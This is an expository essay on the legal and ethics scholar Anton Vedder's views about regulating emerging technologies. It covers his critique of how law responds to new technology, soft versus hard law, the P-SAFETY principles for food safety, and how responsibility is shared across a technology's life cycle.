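# Anton Vedder on how law and ethics should regulate emerging technologies

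## Why Vedder thinks law and ethics respond badly to new technology

Anton Vedder, a scholar of ethics and technology law, writes about how lawyers, ethicists and governments should deal with emerging technologies, meaning those still in development or newly on the market, whose social effects people do not yet know well. In 2008, when his essay *De oudere en de paradoxale gevolgen van nieuwe technologieën* appeared, he was associate professor of ethics and law at TILT, Tilburg University's centre for law, technology and society. He joined KU Leuven's Centre for IT and IP Law in July 2014, according to *Anton Vedder*, his entry in the Flemish research database researchportal.be. He is now emeritus professor of technology, law and ethics at Leuven, and his main interest is how technological change and basic moral and legal notions affect each other, according to *Contributors*, the author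 notes to a Cambridge handbook on AI (Smuha, 2025).

The database lists 35 of Vedder's projects, including work on sharing health data across European borders, the security of connected medical devices, robots for automated insect farms and the cognitive enhancement of judges. Another project, dated 2019 on researchportal.be, concerned technologies for enhancing mood. He has also written on profiling, in which organisations mine large data sets for patterns and apply those patterns to people. He co-wrote much of this work, for instance with Erik Kamenjasevic on human enhancement and with Laurens Naudts on AI and equality. Publication lists also include doctoral theses under Vedder's name, but the arguments in those theses are not his unless he makes them himself elsewhere.

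### Rules, guidelines and the pace of technology

Hard law consists of binding rules that courts or authorities can enforce, such as statutes and EU regulations. Soft law consists of guidelines, codes, standards and declarations that are meant to steer conduct but are not legally binding. Ethical principles are general moral standards, such as fairness or transparency, that people must interpret before using them to settle a case. Suppose a company sells sensors that track an elderly person's movements at home. Data protection statutes bind the company. A code of conduct for the care sector might set stricter rules, but without legal force. Respect for autonomy matters too, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a sensor that reminds someone to eat supports autonomy or erodes it.

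Hard law is slow because a parliament has to agree that there is a problem, define its terms and vote, and engineers may have moved on by then. Emerging technologies make this worse because the evidence about them comes late. Leenes (2026), in *Regulating the new*, a textbook from Tilburg Law School, adopts a definition by Daniele Rotolo and colleagues that describes an emerging technology as radically novel, fast-growing, and likely to have its greatest impact in a future that is still uncertain. The legislator must therefore either act on guesses or wait until people have built their habits around the technology.

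Vedder thinks law and ethics respond badly to new technology because of the attitude of the people who respond. Many lawyers say instead that the law cannot keep up. The University of Edinburgh's report *Three Decades @ the Crossroads of IP, ICT and Law conference* summarises a talk whose speaker called that an over-simplification. She attributed the problem to uncertainty about a technology's effects and about which norms are appropriate to it.

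Vedder makes this argument in his inaugural lecture, *Technologische vernieuwing en vernieuwing van ethiek en recht* (2019), or "Technological renewal and the renewal of ethics and law". He starts from the enormous speed of technological development and asks how law and ethics should respond. He focuses on why the two disciplines find it hard to keep "an open and future-oriented attitude towards technology", and does not give conclusive answers to particular legal and ethical questions. He blames the difficulty on three tendencies: attention to the technology instead of the practices it changes, professional conservatism, and a negative view of technology in European culture. If he is right, passing laws faster would not help much, because the same people would bring the same habits to the work.

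The lecture is a 32-page book in Dutch, and only its abstract seems to be available online. According to the abstract, Vedder illustrates each tendency and shows its often unintended effects on legal and ethical responses, but the abstract doesn't include the illustrations or specify the effects. The 2008 essay on older people and the paradoxical effects of new technologies is the best guide to what he may have in mind. It predates the lecture by eleven years, so it is evidence of how he thinks rather than of what he said in the lecture.

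### The device and the practice

Vedder holds that lawyers and ethicists tend to concentrate on a technology when they should concentrate on the practices and routines it changes. His essay focuses on these practices, beginning with a mother who lives alone and likes it. After she turns eighty-four, her sight fails quickly and she grows forgetful. She leaves the toaster or a gas ring on, and there are small fires. The man with the mobile shop sells her food past its date. A stranger walks in through an open back door, and she calmly talks him into leaving. Her children, who worry more than she does, arrange meals on wheels, household help and district nursing. After a year of accidents and near-accidents, she gives in and moves to a care home, where she spends her last few years but never feels at home.

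By then, engineers were developing systems that might have let such a woman stay at home. Sensors register how the resident usually eats, moves and spends her day. If the back door is unlocked, the system alerts her, and if she does not react, it alerts someone close to her. Vedder treats this as an early case of ambient intelligence, technology embedded in people's surroundings that detects their needs and responds to them. He expects it to grow more powerful through "converging technologies", the combination of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science.

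Vedder asks how the sensor changes care, which is easy to miss if one sees it only as a device that collects data. The older person gains independence and, in one sense, privacy, since some people would rather have a robot help them in the bath than a complete stranger. Her children can stop worrying. But she loses the contact she had with others only because she needed care, such as visits from the district nurse and the people who brought her meals. She can be left alone, or avoid company, for longer. Care workers have to learn to work with machines and with the technicians who maintain them. The resident, the institution or company that offers the system and the professionals who keep it running share responsibility, so it can be hard to establish who answers for a mishap. Vedder thinks transparency and clear procedures will be necessary here, and expects that technology itself can provide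 part of the solution.

Vedder does not draw this inference in the essay, but his case suggests that a legislator focused on the device would regulate the accuracy of the sensor and the security of its data. Such rules could be excellent and still do nothing about the visits that stopped or the blurred responsibility. Leenes, who makes much the same point about use and context, adds another problem. A regulator who focuses on the name of a new technology, such as "e-commerce", may not notice that the existing law on distance selling already covers it, and may write unnecessary rules. Leenes uses the railway to show that a technology can change practices in ways the artefact itself does not suggest. American towns kept their own local times until the railways needed a common one, and at one point Buffalo had three times and Pittsburgh six.

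However, the advice to "look at the practice" leaves open which features of the practice matter, as Leenes concedes about his own approach. A regulator needs some knowledge of self-driving cars, and of the traffic rules that depend on there being a driver, to see that the absence of a driver matters more than the car's colour or number of wheels, which are irrelevant. Sometimes the hazard also comes from the technology itself. Titanium dioxide is white in bulk and translucent at the nanoscale, and nanoparticles in general are far more reactive than larger pieces of the same material. The EU requires manufacturers to mark nano-ingredients on the label, and such a rule has to refer to the technology.

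*Security Applications for Converging Technologies* (Teeuw, Vedder and colleagues, 2008) studied the impact of converging technologies on the constitutional state and the legal order. Its contents list has a chapter each on nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and the cognitive sciences, followed by scenarios of use in the security sector and then an assessment of social and normative effects. Since Vedder's own work also starts with the technology, the sensible reading of the first tendency is that lawyers go wrong by stopping there.

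### Professional conservatism

Vedder's second criticism is that people who work in law and ethics, his own fields, are conservative by habit. In *Disruptie voor juristen*, notes on what kinds of lawyer the future needs, the Ghent law professor De Vos (2017) also calls the legal world slow and naturally conservative about major changes. Neither the notes nor the abstract of Vedder's lecture offers evidence for this.

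Vedder explains how conservatism goes wrong. People usually judge a technological development by current norms, but those norms rest on assumptions about a world without that development. Vedder thinks this can lead people to stop the development too early and lose its benefits, or to condemn the technology when they should be rethinking the assumptions behind their norms.

Privacy is his clearest case. The Dutch and European data protection rules in force in 2008, before the GDPR, defined personal data simply as data that someone can trace to an individual, and gave that individual rights of consent, access and correction. A single sensor that occasionally registers an object at some spot in a house reveals almost nothing about anybody. But when its readings are combined with those of other sensors, the fact that there are no pets, the resident's name and age, and how she moves in different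 moods, they become part of a detailed description of her life. That description disappears if the data are separated again. Almost any item of data can therefore become personal or stop being personal, depending on what the holder combines it with. Lawyers who defend the traditional concept are defending one that no longer identifies what needs protection. Vedder wants regulators to be willing to take a radically different approach to data about people, though he insists that he is not condemning the technology.

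His treatment of autonomy is bolder and, on balance, less convincing. The monitoring system helps an old person make and carry out decisions, but also makes her dependent on whoever designs and maintains it. Vedder finds it more interesting to describe this dependence as a change in autonomy than to condemn it by current standards as a loss. He observes that schooling restricts people's freedom and shapes their behaviour, yet hardly anyone calls it an attack on autonomy, because it is part of the normal background against which we judge whether someone acts freely. Brainwashing and hypnosis fall outside that background and make us uneasy. Guidance by ambient technology could become as normal as schooling, and we would then be uneasy only about interventions that lead an old person to behave in ways that clearly do not fit her known patterns.

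The fact that people will get used to something does not show that they should. The comparison with schooling also makes care systems look more accountable than they may be, since schools commonly answer to parents, inspectors and parliaments, while a commercial care system may answer mainly to whoever pays for it. The proposed warning sign has a practical weakness too. The system must keep a record of someone's patterns to detect a departure from them, and steering that works slowly enough would change the patterns without ever departing from them. A conservative ethicist who kept the old idea of autonomy would at least continue to ask who is doing the steering.

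Conservatism also has a good purpose in law, because people plan around rules and could not do so if courts revised their concepts for each invention. Leenes points out that contract and tort law have coped with major social changes since Roman times. He also cites the US Supreme Court's 2023 decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation over an image of the musician Prince, which the court reached by ordinary copyright doctrine. That case did not involve AI, so it proves little about how well old doctrine can deal with AI.

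Another objection is that lawyers and legislators seem quick to make rules. Leenes describes a "call-to-regulate" reflex whenever something new appears, and within a few years almost every American state had passed a statute on ride-hailing services such as Uber. The University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR, 2025) announced a talk by Peggy Valcke, a professor at Vedder's centre in Leuven, on the exponential growth of European information law over thirty years. These facts would refute the charge of conservatism if it meant reluctance to make rules, but it need not mean that. A legislature can pass many new rules that all depend on one old concept, which is Vedder's complaint about data protection. A better test of his claim would be to measure how often new statutes revise the concepts they inherit, and he does not appear to have done this.

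### A negative view of technology in Europe

The last of the three tendencies is a "negativist approach of technology inherent to European culture". It probably affects where rules place the burden of proof. Leenes contrasts regulators who begin by asking "may we?" with regulators who begin by asking "why not?". The first group leans towards the precautionary principle and holds a technology back until it has proved safe, while the second allows it and deals with any harm afterwards. A legislator who expects harm will tend to ask "may we?" and will count the damage a technology might do more carefully than the good that people forgo without it. That good is hard to see, because no one files a complaint about a device that never reached the market. In the essay, it would be a few more years at home for someone like the mother.

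This claim about Europe is very difficult to assess. Leenes offers some impressionistic support by contrasting dystopian Western ideas about robots with a more harmonious attitude in Japan, Korea and China. But he groups the United States with Europe, which makes it hard to attribute specifically European rules to a specifically European attitude. He does separate the two on genetically modified crops, following the engineer Braden Allenby, who says that Americans treat them as an industrial matter and Europeans as a question of landscape. There are also historical counterexamples. Nineteenth-century Prussia subsidised commercially unviable railways because it wanted them for its armies, which a culture with an inherent distaste for machines would be unlikely to do. "European culture" also covers dozens of countries and several centuries. Testing the claim would require comparable data on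 attitudes across countries, and evidence that those attitudes account for the rules, rather than industry lobbying or constitutional tradition. The abstract cites no such data or evidence.

Caution can also be correct. Some harms are irreversible, and Leenes gives the ban on human reproductive cloning as a case where lawmakers reasonably acted first. People who are critical of technology are also not always attached to existing law. According to Computable, Britta van Beers, professor of law, ethics and biotechnology at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, argued in her own inaugural lecture that the law must be rewritten so that big science, big data and big tech do not decide what the human measure is once it is possible to modify foetuses. By Vedder's categories she would count as wary of technology but not conservative about law. The second and third tendencies can therefore occur separately,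 and a remedy for one may not change the other.

Vedder objects to judging a technology before anyone has looked at how it would change people's lives. He also warns in the essay against announcing great changes too readily, though he predicts that ambient intelligence and converging technologies will thoroughly change people and their surroundings within 15 to 20 years (between 2023 and 2028). He sees that interval as a chance to prepare step by step.

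## What ethics and soft law can do before legislation exists

Lawyers who have fifteen or twenty years to prepare for a technology will spend much of that time without a statute on it, and many turn to ethics instead. Van Dijk and Casiraghi (2020) call this "ethification", the growing use of ethical principles, committees and advisory groups in European policy on risky technologies. The practice began in medicine and the life sciences and more recently spread to data protection and AI.

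### What lawyers can ask of ethics

Vedder wrote a short chapter, *Mind the gap* (2019), for a book marking thirty years of his centre in Leuven. According to its subtitle, the chapter is about managing what legal scholars expect from ethics when they bring it questions the law cannot answer yet. This suggests that he thinks they expect too much. The catalogue entry has no abstract, so it is unclear which expectations he rejects or what role he sees for ethics.

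In a later paper on food safety, *Principle-based recommendations for big data and machine learning in food safety*, Sapienza and Vedder (2021) cite the chapter when they say that anyone who borrows ethical principles should select them by criteria fixed in advance, to prevent arbitrariness and partiality. There are so many guidelines that a lawyer can otherwise find one to support almost any conclusion. It also matters who wrote them. According to Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, governments and companies together produced 48% of the AI ethics documents in recent surveys of the field, in roughly equal shares.

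Ethics can also clarify what a law is supposed to protect. In *Safety, Security and Ethics*, Vedder (2020) asks why we should value safety and security. He thinks lawmakers would benefit from a more precise understanding of the two concepts and the moral assumptions behind them, especially when they have to balance a security measure against other values. For example, a city that wants cameras in a railway station has to know whether it is worried about accidents or attacks before it can say how much privacy travellers should give up. Ethics can help prepare that decision, which someone with authority still has to make.

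### Principles for food safety

The food safety paper is the best example of Vedder using ethical principles where the law is incomplete. Sapienza is its first author, although researchportal.be lists only Vedder. The paper concerns the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU institutions on risks such as pesticide residues. It has no laboratories, so it depends on data from member states, companies and independent studies. EFSA has become interested in machine learning, which could search the scientific literature for hazards, classify harmful substances, group countries by how exposed their consumers are, and predict outbreaks.

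A reform that took effect in March 2021 requires EFSA to publish more of the data behind its opinions, but does not specifically require it to publish the algorithms. Data protection law offers limited help because EFSA mostly works with aggregated survey answers, which no longer concern identifiable people. The GDPR's article on automated decisions does not apply because officials make the decisions. Sapienza and Vedder think ethics can guide people in this situation, where a technology is coming into use and the norms binding its users are incomplete.

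Sapienza and Vedder borrow a distinction from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. "Hard ethics" is used to challenge existing law and help decide what new law should contain, while "soft ethics" concerns what people ought to do beyond what existing law requires. Sapienza and Vedder choose soft ethics. Their principles therefore supplement food law and data protection law on points that neither covers, rather than preceding law altogether.

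The resulting model, P-SAFETY, has six principles:

- Security: protect data against outsiders, and make sure nobody has tampered with the data that a model learns from.
- Accountability: establish who monitors the algorithms and who answers for their mistakes.
- Fairness: give minority diets proper weight, since what people eat can reveal their religion or ethnic origin.
- Explainability: use models whose results people can understand.
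- Transparency: let independent researchers see enough of the data and algorithms to check the predictions.
- Privacy: interpret the other five with informational privacy in mind, for instance by limiting transparency where it would expose raw personal data.

(The abstract calls the first principle "safety", an awkward slip for an author who had asked lawmakers to be precise about safety and security.)

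Sapienza and Vedder selected their principles from official documents of the EU, Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands. They kept those on which there was some consensus, dropped those that did not suit food risk assessment for technical or legal reasons, and adapted the rest. This procedure makes the choice less arbitrary. However, agreement among governments does not show that a principle is right, and a list drawn only from official documents may still be partial.

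The principle of explainability can give a regulator specific guidance. It requires models to produce results that people can understand. In food safety, those people are the scientists who assess a risk, the officials who act on the assessment, and the public. Sapienza and Vedder recommend assessing how explainable each method is, to identify cases where machine learning should not replace traditional methods. A study that EFSA commissioned had already scored some algorithms in this way. If EFSA uses an opaque model, it should check the results against a comparable deterministic method, one that always gives the same output for the same input. If the model is too opaque for anyone to examine a possible risk closely, officials should count that opacity as part of the scientific uncertainty, which may lead them to the most cautious decision under the precautionary principle.

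In this last step, officials would be cautious about the pesticide rather than about machine learning as such, so the step is compatible with Vedder's complaint about a negative view of technology in Europe. The rule also gives a company seeking approval for its product a reason to submit evidence from a model that people can understand.

The second step is the most practical, because an auditor could check whether EFSA ran the second model. It is also the easiest to criticise, because machine learning is most valuable where older methods are inadequate, and there may be no comparable method to check it against. If there is one and the two disagree, EFSA needs to know which to trust. Sapienza and Vedder mention a case in which a deterministic and a probabilistic model of exposure to pesticides gave nearly identical forecasts. This is reassuring, but it does not help when models disagree.

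The model also does not set a sufficient level of explainability or rank the principles in case they conflict. Sapienza and Vedder doubt that outsiders will often be able to check results, because confidentiality rules, copyright and trade secrets protect the data and algorithms. They also think EFSA may lack the powers and money to monitor the algorithms that companies use. Suppose a company's study relies on one algorithm, and EFSA uses another to review the literature that includes the study. If EFSA's resulting opinion is wrong even though the data were good and the software worked, it is unclear who should be held responsible, and the EU's courts do not review EFSA's scientific opinions.

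Sapienza and Vedder describe their recommendations as broad normative statements to support decisions. They decline to draft technical rules or legislation because no one has a proven method for turning principles into practice. They have not tested the model empirically. Writing when the AI Act was still a proposal, they suggest combining binding law with soft law, such as codes of conduct, in the next stage.

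### Drafting a framework to find the gaps

In *Stepping Stones for a Legal Framework for Human Enhancement*, Kamenjasevic and Vedder (2021) ask whether it makes sense to strive for a single legal framework for human enhancement technologies, which aim to improve people's capacities rather than to treat illness. They answer yes, because enhancement takes many forms and they expect AI to add more. They also conclude that we will probably never have a complete framework, but the attempt is useful because it should show where existing legislation has gaps and where laws overlap and may conflict.

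A company might sell students a headset that stimulates the brain to help them concentrate. Anyone drafting a general framework would have to ask whether the rules on medical devices cover a product for healthy people, whether consumer law covers a promise of better marks, and whether a university may ban the headset from exams. The drafter might find a gap, such as the lack of any limit on how strong the stimulation may be, or an overlap, such as two laws that require different safety tests. A legislature could then fix these problems one by one, without first agreeing on what enhancement is.

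This plan is sensible, partly because it is modest. But the law rightly leaves many things alone, so the drafter needs ethical principles to decide which gaps to fill. In that respect, the method complements the one in the food safety paper. The method may also miss the problem that Vedder blames on professional conservatism. A statute built on an outdated concept, such as the old definition of personal data, can look complete to someone who checks only for missing rules.

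Kamenjasevic (2024), in *Ethical and legal considerations of mood enhancement technology*, separates religious, ideological and rhetorical objections from arguments based on recurring ethical principles, then turns to human rights legislation. This is Kamenjasevic's own later work, not evidence of Vedder's views, but it suggests how ethical and legal analysis might fit together.

### Soft law without sanctions

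No one can fine EFSA for ignoring the P-SAFETY model, so critics of soft law consider such models weak at best. Supporters of soft law also acknowledge this weakness. According to Carnegie Council's *Approches non contraignantes de la gouvernance de l'IA* (2021), Gary Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez of Arizona State University have studied soft law as an alternative to traditional AI regulation, which many people think hinders innovation and soon becomes outdated. But Marchant has called soft-law measures "very imperfect governance tools" because no one can enforce them or hold anyone accountable under them.

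Some evidence suggests that ethical codes do little on their own. Corrêa and colleagues cite an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues gave 63 students and 105 professional developers moral dilemmas about software development. McNamara and colleagues found no evidence that the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics influenced the answers. In another study, Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed staff at three Finnish healthcare start-ups, which they chose because they assumed healthcare companies would take ethics more seriously. Staff sometimes expressed ethical concerns but had no clear way of acting on them. One said the developers' responsibility was "to keep the project on schedule".

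Three start-ups are a very small sample, and the experiment tested a general code on individuals. Sapienza and Vedder's recommendations differ because a public authority could adopt them as procedures and train its staff to follow them. The evidence counts against publishing principles and hoping that people will apply them, but it is less informative about principles that an institution has turned into a routine.

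A more serious charge is that soft law can delay or prevent legislation. Molavi Vasse'i (2019), in *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, says the non-binding guidelines from the European Commission's expert group delay effective law enforcement. Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, argue that the real purpose of many corporate ethics boards is political. Companies set up boards and guidelines while regulators are still trying to understand a problem, and these serve their purpose if they prevent or weaken legislation. On this account, soft law is most harmful before legislation exists, which is when Vedder finds ethics useful.

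Nevertheless, Delacroix and Wagner do not want to abandon ethics. They think the critics and the companies both wrongly assume that ethics and regulation compete, so that one can grow only if the other shrinks. Delacroix and Wagner understand ethics as the open question of how we should live, which people must keep asking as circumstances change. Law can restrain the powerful so that people are free to answer that question, and they can use ethics to criticise the law.

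Delacroix and Wagner take British healthcare as their model. Under the Bolam test, set by a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepts the practice. Critics say this hands the law's job to the medical profession. Delacroix and Wagner prefer the view of the legal scholar Jonathan Montgomery, who thinks the law should protect clinical freedom so that doctors can act on professional values, provided that the profession and the public work out those values together. Until 1995 the General Medical Council's guidance mainly listed misconduct that could cost doctors their registration, but after that it began to describe good medical practice. Mental health law also requires lay members on the tribunals that review whether a patient's detention is justified. Courts and statutes can still intervene, and they sometimes remove professional discretion altogether.

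This is a good answer to the claim that ethics must displace law, but it depends on institutions that AI mostly lacks. Delacroix and Wagner admit that the ACM and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers do not specify meaningful consequences for members who break their rules. They want professional bodies to be willing to expel such members, and say that the state must provide accountability if those bodies are not. Corrêa and colleagues report a further difficulty raised by the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt. Doctors share the aim of restoring health, have a long ethical tradition and can lose their licences. Software developers work towards whatever the market demands, and in many countries they need no licence, so expulsion from a professional body would not stop them working.

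EFSA falls somewhere between the two. It is a public authority with a defined purpose, and has less reason than a technology company to use ethics to avoid legislation. But, at least for its scientific opinions, it lacks the backing that courts give medical ethics in Britain. The P-SAFETY model would probably work better if EU law required EFSA to explain any departure from it. Sapienza and Vedder do not propose this, though it would fit their suggestion to combine hard and soft law.

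### From guideline to statute

Soft law can also lead to binding rules. Johnson and Bowman (2021), in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance*, find that voluntary international standards did more than any other instrument to fill the gaps in the governance of nanotechnology, and eventually influenced national policy. A standard becomes binding when a legislature incorporates it into law, but companies may comply earlier for the sake of trade or reputation. Still, only 39 members took part in the main international committee on nanotechnology standards in 2021, and some standards bodies charge for participation, so those who cannot pay may later be bound by rules they did not help write.

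AI governance has moved quickly from soft law to hard law. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), traces the AI Act's requirements on transparency and accountability to the expert group's 2019 guidelines. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024, although Johnson and Bowman had thought such a convention unlikely three years earlier. These cases weaken the claim that soft law always prevents legislation, but they do not show that soft law causes legislation or that the laws would have been weaker or later without it.

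American states provide a more recent example. Delacroix and Wagner mention that California once passed a measure "expressing support" for the Asilomar principles, 23 guidelines for AI from a 2017 conference. Some AI developers had also voluntarily published safety frameworks describing how they manage severe risks from their models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, now requires large developers to publish such frameworks and to report safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frameworks from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

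Vedder does not appear to have written about either law. Both laws turned a promise that companies could once drop without penalty into a legal duty, which is evidence against the view that voluntary commitments only delay regulation. But developers wrote the first safety frameworks, and legislators then made such frameworks a central part of what the law requires. This gives some support to Delacroix and Wagner's worry that companies use soft law to shape regulation as well as to prevent it.

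## When to look for harms and who must act on them

The companies that wrote those safety frameworks know their models best, which is a good reason to make them look for harms. But they may know much less about what happens once millions of people use the models, and they cannot deal with every harm they find. In *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?*, written long before such models existed, Vedder and Custers (2009) ask when people should look for a technology's consequences, who should look, and who should act on what they find.

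Vedder and Custers use ultrafast communication as their example. An optical fibre could carry more than 100 terabits per second, but the electronic nodes that receive and forward data generally handled about one gigabit per second, so engineers were developing nodes that process light directly. Vedder and Custers expect several drawbacks. People will find it harder to judge who is behind a website. Police and intelligence services will have far more data to search, and their risk profiles may point to innocent people. Those who cannot afford the network or do not know how to use it will be excluded. These problems have little to do with optics, and most appear only after a technology is on the market, so a specialist in optical switches is not especially well placed to foresee them.

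### Finding a harm and dealing with it

Vedder and Custers divide a technology's life into three phases: research and development, production, and introduction into the market and society. Engineers are involved in the early phases but have limited influence on how the technology enters the market. End users influence its use but can do little about research or production. Many of those involved therefore have a limited view of the risks and opportunities.

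Vedder and Custers separate the responsibility to identify benefits and drawbacks from the responsibility to respond to them. Identifying them takes technical expertise and a sense of what would help or harm society, while responding takes power. For example, an engineer who discovers that making a product will damage the environment has a duty to identify the risk, but need not be responsible for solving it. An environmental organisation that hears about the risk from the engineer may have a duty to act, because it is in a much better position to do so.

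This distinction lets us blame the engineer for keeping quiet without blaming them for failing to close the factory. However, it works only if the engineer is free to speak. Vedder and Custers want all parties to communicate throughout every phase, but they do not discuss employers who forbid it. Laws that protect whistleblowers would fill part of this gap.

Regulation is one of several ways to respond to a drawback. Vedder and Custers warn that people who consider drawbacks may be tempted to think only of prohibition, and mention the early American restrictions on stem cell research. If the parties talk early enough, they may find a technical solution during development, or discover that none will work and that the product needs accompanying measures when it reaches the market. For instance, the makers of a confusing device can simplify it, or someone can teach people to use it. Vedder and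 Custers add that even an unavoidable drawback does not necessarily require regulation. This is consistent with Vedder's later criticism of the negative view of technology in Europe.

### Building values into the design

Vedder and Custers developed this scheme partly in reaction to value-sensitive design, the practice of building moral values into a technology while designing it. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning describe a method with three kinds of investigation. In conceptual investigations, designers ask whom a system affects and which values are at stake. In empirical investigations, they study how people understand those values and what they do in practice. In technical investigations, they examine which features support or hinder the values, and try to design better ones. The method also covers "indirect stakeholders", people affected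 by a system they never use, such as patients whose doctors keep computerised records.

One of their cases concerns cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser. Friedman and her team first worked out what informed consent requires online, including that users understand what they are agreeing to and have a clear chance to refuse. They then checked five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against these criteria. In 1999, as in 1995, both browsers accepted all cookies unless the user changed the settings. The team redesigned the Mozilla browser to list each cookie in a sidebar as it arrived. While testing their designs, they realised that people who face too many consent requests may start to answer them without thinking, so they added "minimal distraction" to their criteria.

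Vedder and Custers object to the approach for two reasons. People cannot know all the advantages and drawbacks of a technology at the design stage, so appraisal should start there and continue afterwards. A focus on design also draws attention away from later phases and from everyone except the engineers. They see a growing tendency to allow interference with flawed technology only before it reaches the market, and cite Bush administration plans to limit liability to risks foreseeable at the time of design. Such a rule might leave no one liable for unforeseen harms.

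The complaint about knowledge is correct, but a little unfair to Friedman and her colleagues. They hold that a technology's features make some values easier to realise and others harder, but that its actual use depends on its users' goals. A screwdriver is good for turning screws, for example, but people also use it to dig up weeds. Friedman and her colleagues therefore expect designers to revise a product after seeing how people use it. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, extend the method to a machine-learning system's whole life cycle, with monitoring for unintended consequences and redesign where necessary, because such a system can adapt until it no longer embodies the values its designers gave it.

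The complaint about excusing other parties is stronger, because even a designer who monitors a product for years has limited powers. Friedman's team could change a browser, but they could not change the websites that set the cookies or the law on consent. Friedman and colleagues do suggest how designers can help people with more power. If a standards committee says that a protocol that protects privacy poorly is the only reasonable choice, a designer can produce a better one, and citizens, advocacy groups and politicians can use it to argue against the committee. This fits well with Vedder and Custers's division between finding a problem and dealing with it.

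Vedder and Custers also propose a design solution that needs outside scrutiny. They recommend encrypting wireless traffic, but not so strongly that the authorities cannot read it when the law allows tapping, and they suggest that trapdoors may help. They refer readers to a report by cryptographers on the risks of such systems without discussing those risks. The obvious risk is that a criminal who gets hold of the key can also use the trapdoor. Engineers are the right people to point this out, but a legislature has to decide whether police access is worth the risk.

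### A tax return on paper

Their proposal to keep offline alternatives for basic needs shows how the scheme could work. Vedder and Custers expect operators to keep the price of a new network low until enough people have joined, then raise it to recover their investment. Competition may later bring it down again. They also expect that some people, especially older people, will lack the necessary skills, and that shops and offices will close because most of their customers have moved online, as music shops, travel agencies and bank branches were already doing.

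Vedder and Custers suggest free access points in places such as libraries, along with education and simpler equipment. They think it reasonable to provide offline alternatives for basic needs if some people still cannot use the network, even when those alternatives are no longer profitable. They do not generally count booking a flight as a basic need, but buying clothes or filing a tax return may be one.

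Suppose a government moves tax returns online. During development, the designers can see that the form requires a computer and some confidence in using one, and they can make it simpler. They cannot know how many people will be unable to file, since this depends partly on what internet access will cost in ten years. During production, the contractor can test the system on people who rarely use a computer. After the launch, librarians and organisations for older people will probably be the first to meet people who cannot file. They will understand the problem well but cannot reopen a tax office. The tax authority can keep accepting paper forms, and parliament can require it to do so. Each party has something to do, and the tax authority cannot excuse itself by blaming the designers for the form.

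Tax is an easy case because one public body has the power to solve the problem. Clothes are a harder case because each shop may have good reasons to close, and none has an obvious duty to stay open at a loss. Vedder and Custers do not say who should pay for the unprofitable alternative. The list of basic needs will also change. Being able to use the internet was once a convenience, but it becomes a basic need when people cannot see a bank statement or make a doctor's appointment without it. Someone therefore has to review the list from time to time, which supports Vedder and Custers' view that appraisal should continue after the design stage.

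### Responsibility that many people share

Vedder and Custers prefer overlapping responsibilities to gaps in which nobody is responsible. They anticipate the objection that if everyone is responsible, each person may leave the work to someone else. For example, an engineer who works on one small part of a product may think that its social effects are a matter for others. Vedder and Custers reply that the duties of a consumer organisation or a government do not cancel the engineer's duty, which comes from the engineer's expertise. They say the same about weapons manufacturers, who usually hold the end users responsible, because anyone who makes weapons on a large scale can assume that someone will eventually use them.

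This is a good answer to someone looking for an excuse, but it answers the objection less well, because the objection is a prediction about what people will do. The engineer and everyone else may do nothing even if they have no excuse.

Some evidence suggests that overlapping responsibility can make people less careful. In *Regulatory challenges of robotics*, Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues (2017) cite a study of American aviation by Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok. After a 1994 law limited lawsuits against aircraft manufacturers, accidents fell because aircraft users invested more in safety. Users had apparently been less careful when manufacturers carried more of the liability. The study concerns one industry, and liability for damages differs from a moral duty to look for harms. Still, it counts against assuming that making more parties responsible always improves safety, and it makes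 limits on manufacturers' liability look less harmful than Vedder and Custers suggest.

Vedder's 2008 essay already acknowledged that shared responsibility can make it hard to establish who is accountable for a mishap. The two positions are compatible if many people have a duty to look for harms and give warnings, while one named party is accountable if nobody acts on those warnings. In the tax example, any librarian could report a problem, but the tax authority would have to reply. Vedder and Custers do not propose such a rule, and their scheme would be better with it.

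Gaps are nevertheless a real problem, for example with surgical robots. The Da Vinci system converts a surgeon's hand movements into finer movements of instruments inside the patient. When Leenes and colleagues wrote, European law treated it as a medical device, like a scalpel. It regulated the robot's function, design and construction but set no special qualifications for the surgeon, although operating the robot takes training. In the United States, several lawsuits accused the manufacturer of training surgeons too little. The manufacturer, the hospital and the medical profession could each have made sure that surgeons were ready, but the European rules on devices did not require any of them to.

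### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to control a technology. Early on, people do not know enough about its effects to control it well. Later they know more, but the technology is so well established that changing it is expensive, drastic or impossible. Anticipating likely harms and benefits lets people act while the technology is still easy to change, but they may prepare for the wrong harm. Waiting provides better evidence, but by then some people will already have suffered the harm.

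Leenes and colleagues suggest that the choice should depend partly on what is at stake. Fear of being sued gives surgeons an incentive to train, but a lawsuit comes too late for a patient who has died, so it may be better to set requirements in advance. They also mention that premature legislation may prevent useful technologies from developing. But companies may be reluctant to invest if they do not know which rules will apply to them.

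Appraisal in every phase is a partial answer to Collingridge's dilemma, though Vedder and Custers do not mention him. It helps with the lack of knowledge, because someone who is already watching may notice a problem in the first year instead of the tenth, when it would be much harder to fix. Leenes and colleagues similarly argue that constant reflection, shared between industry and regulators, may let us "steer away from the Collingridge dilemma", since regulators would no longer face a few separate moments when they must decide whether to intervene.

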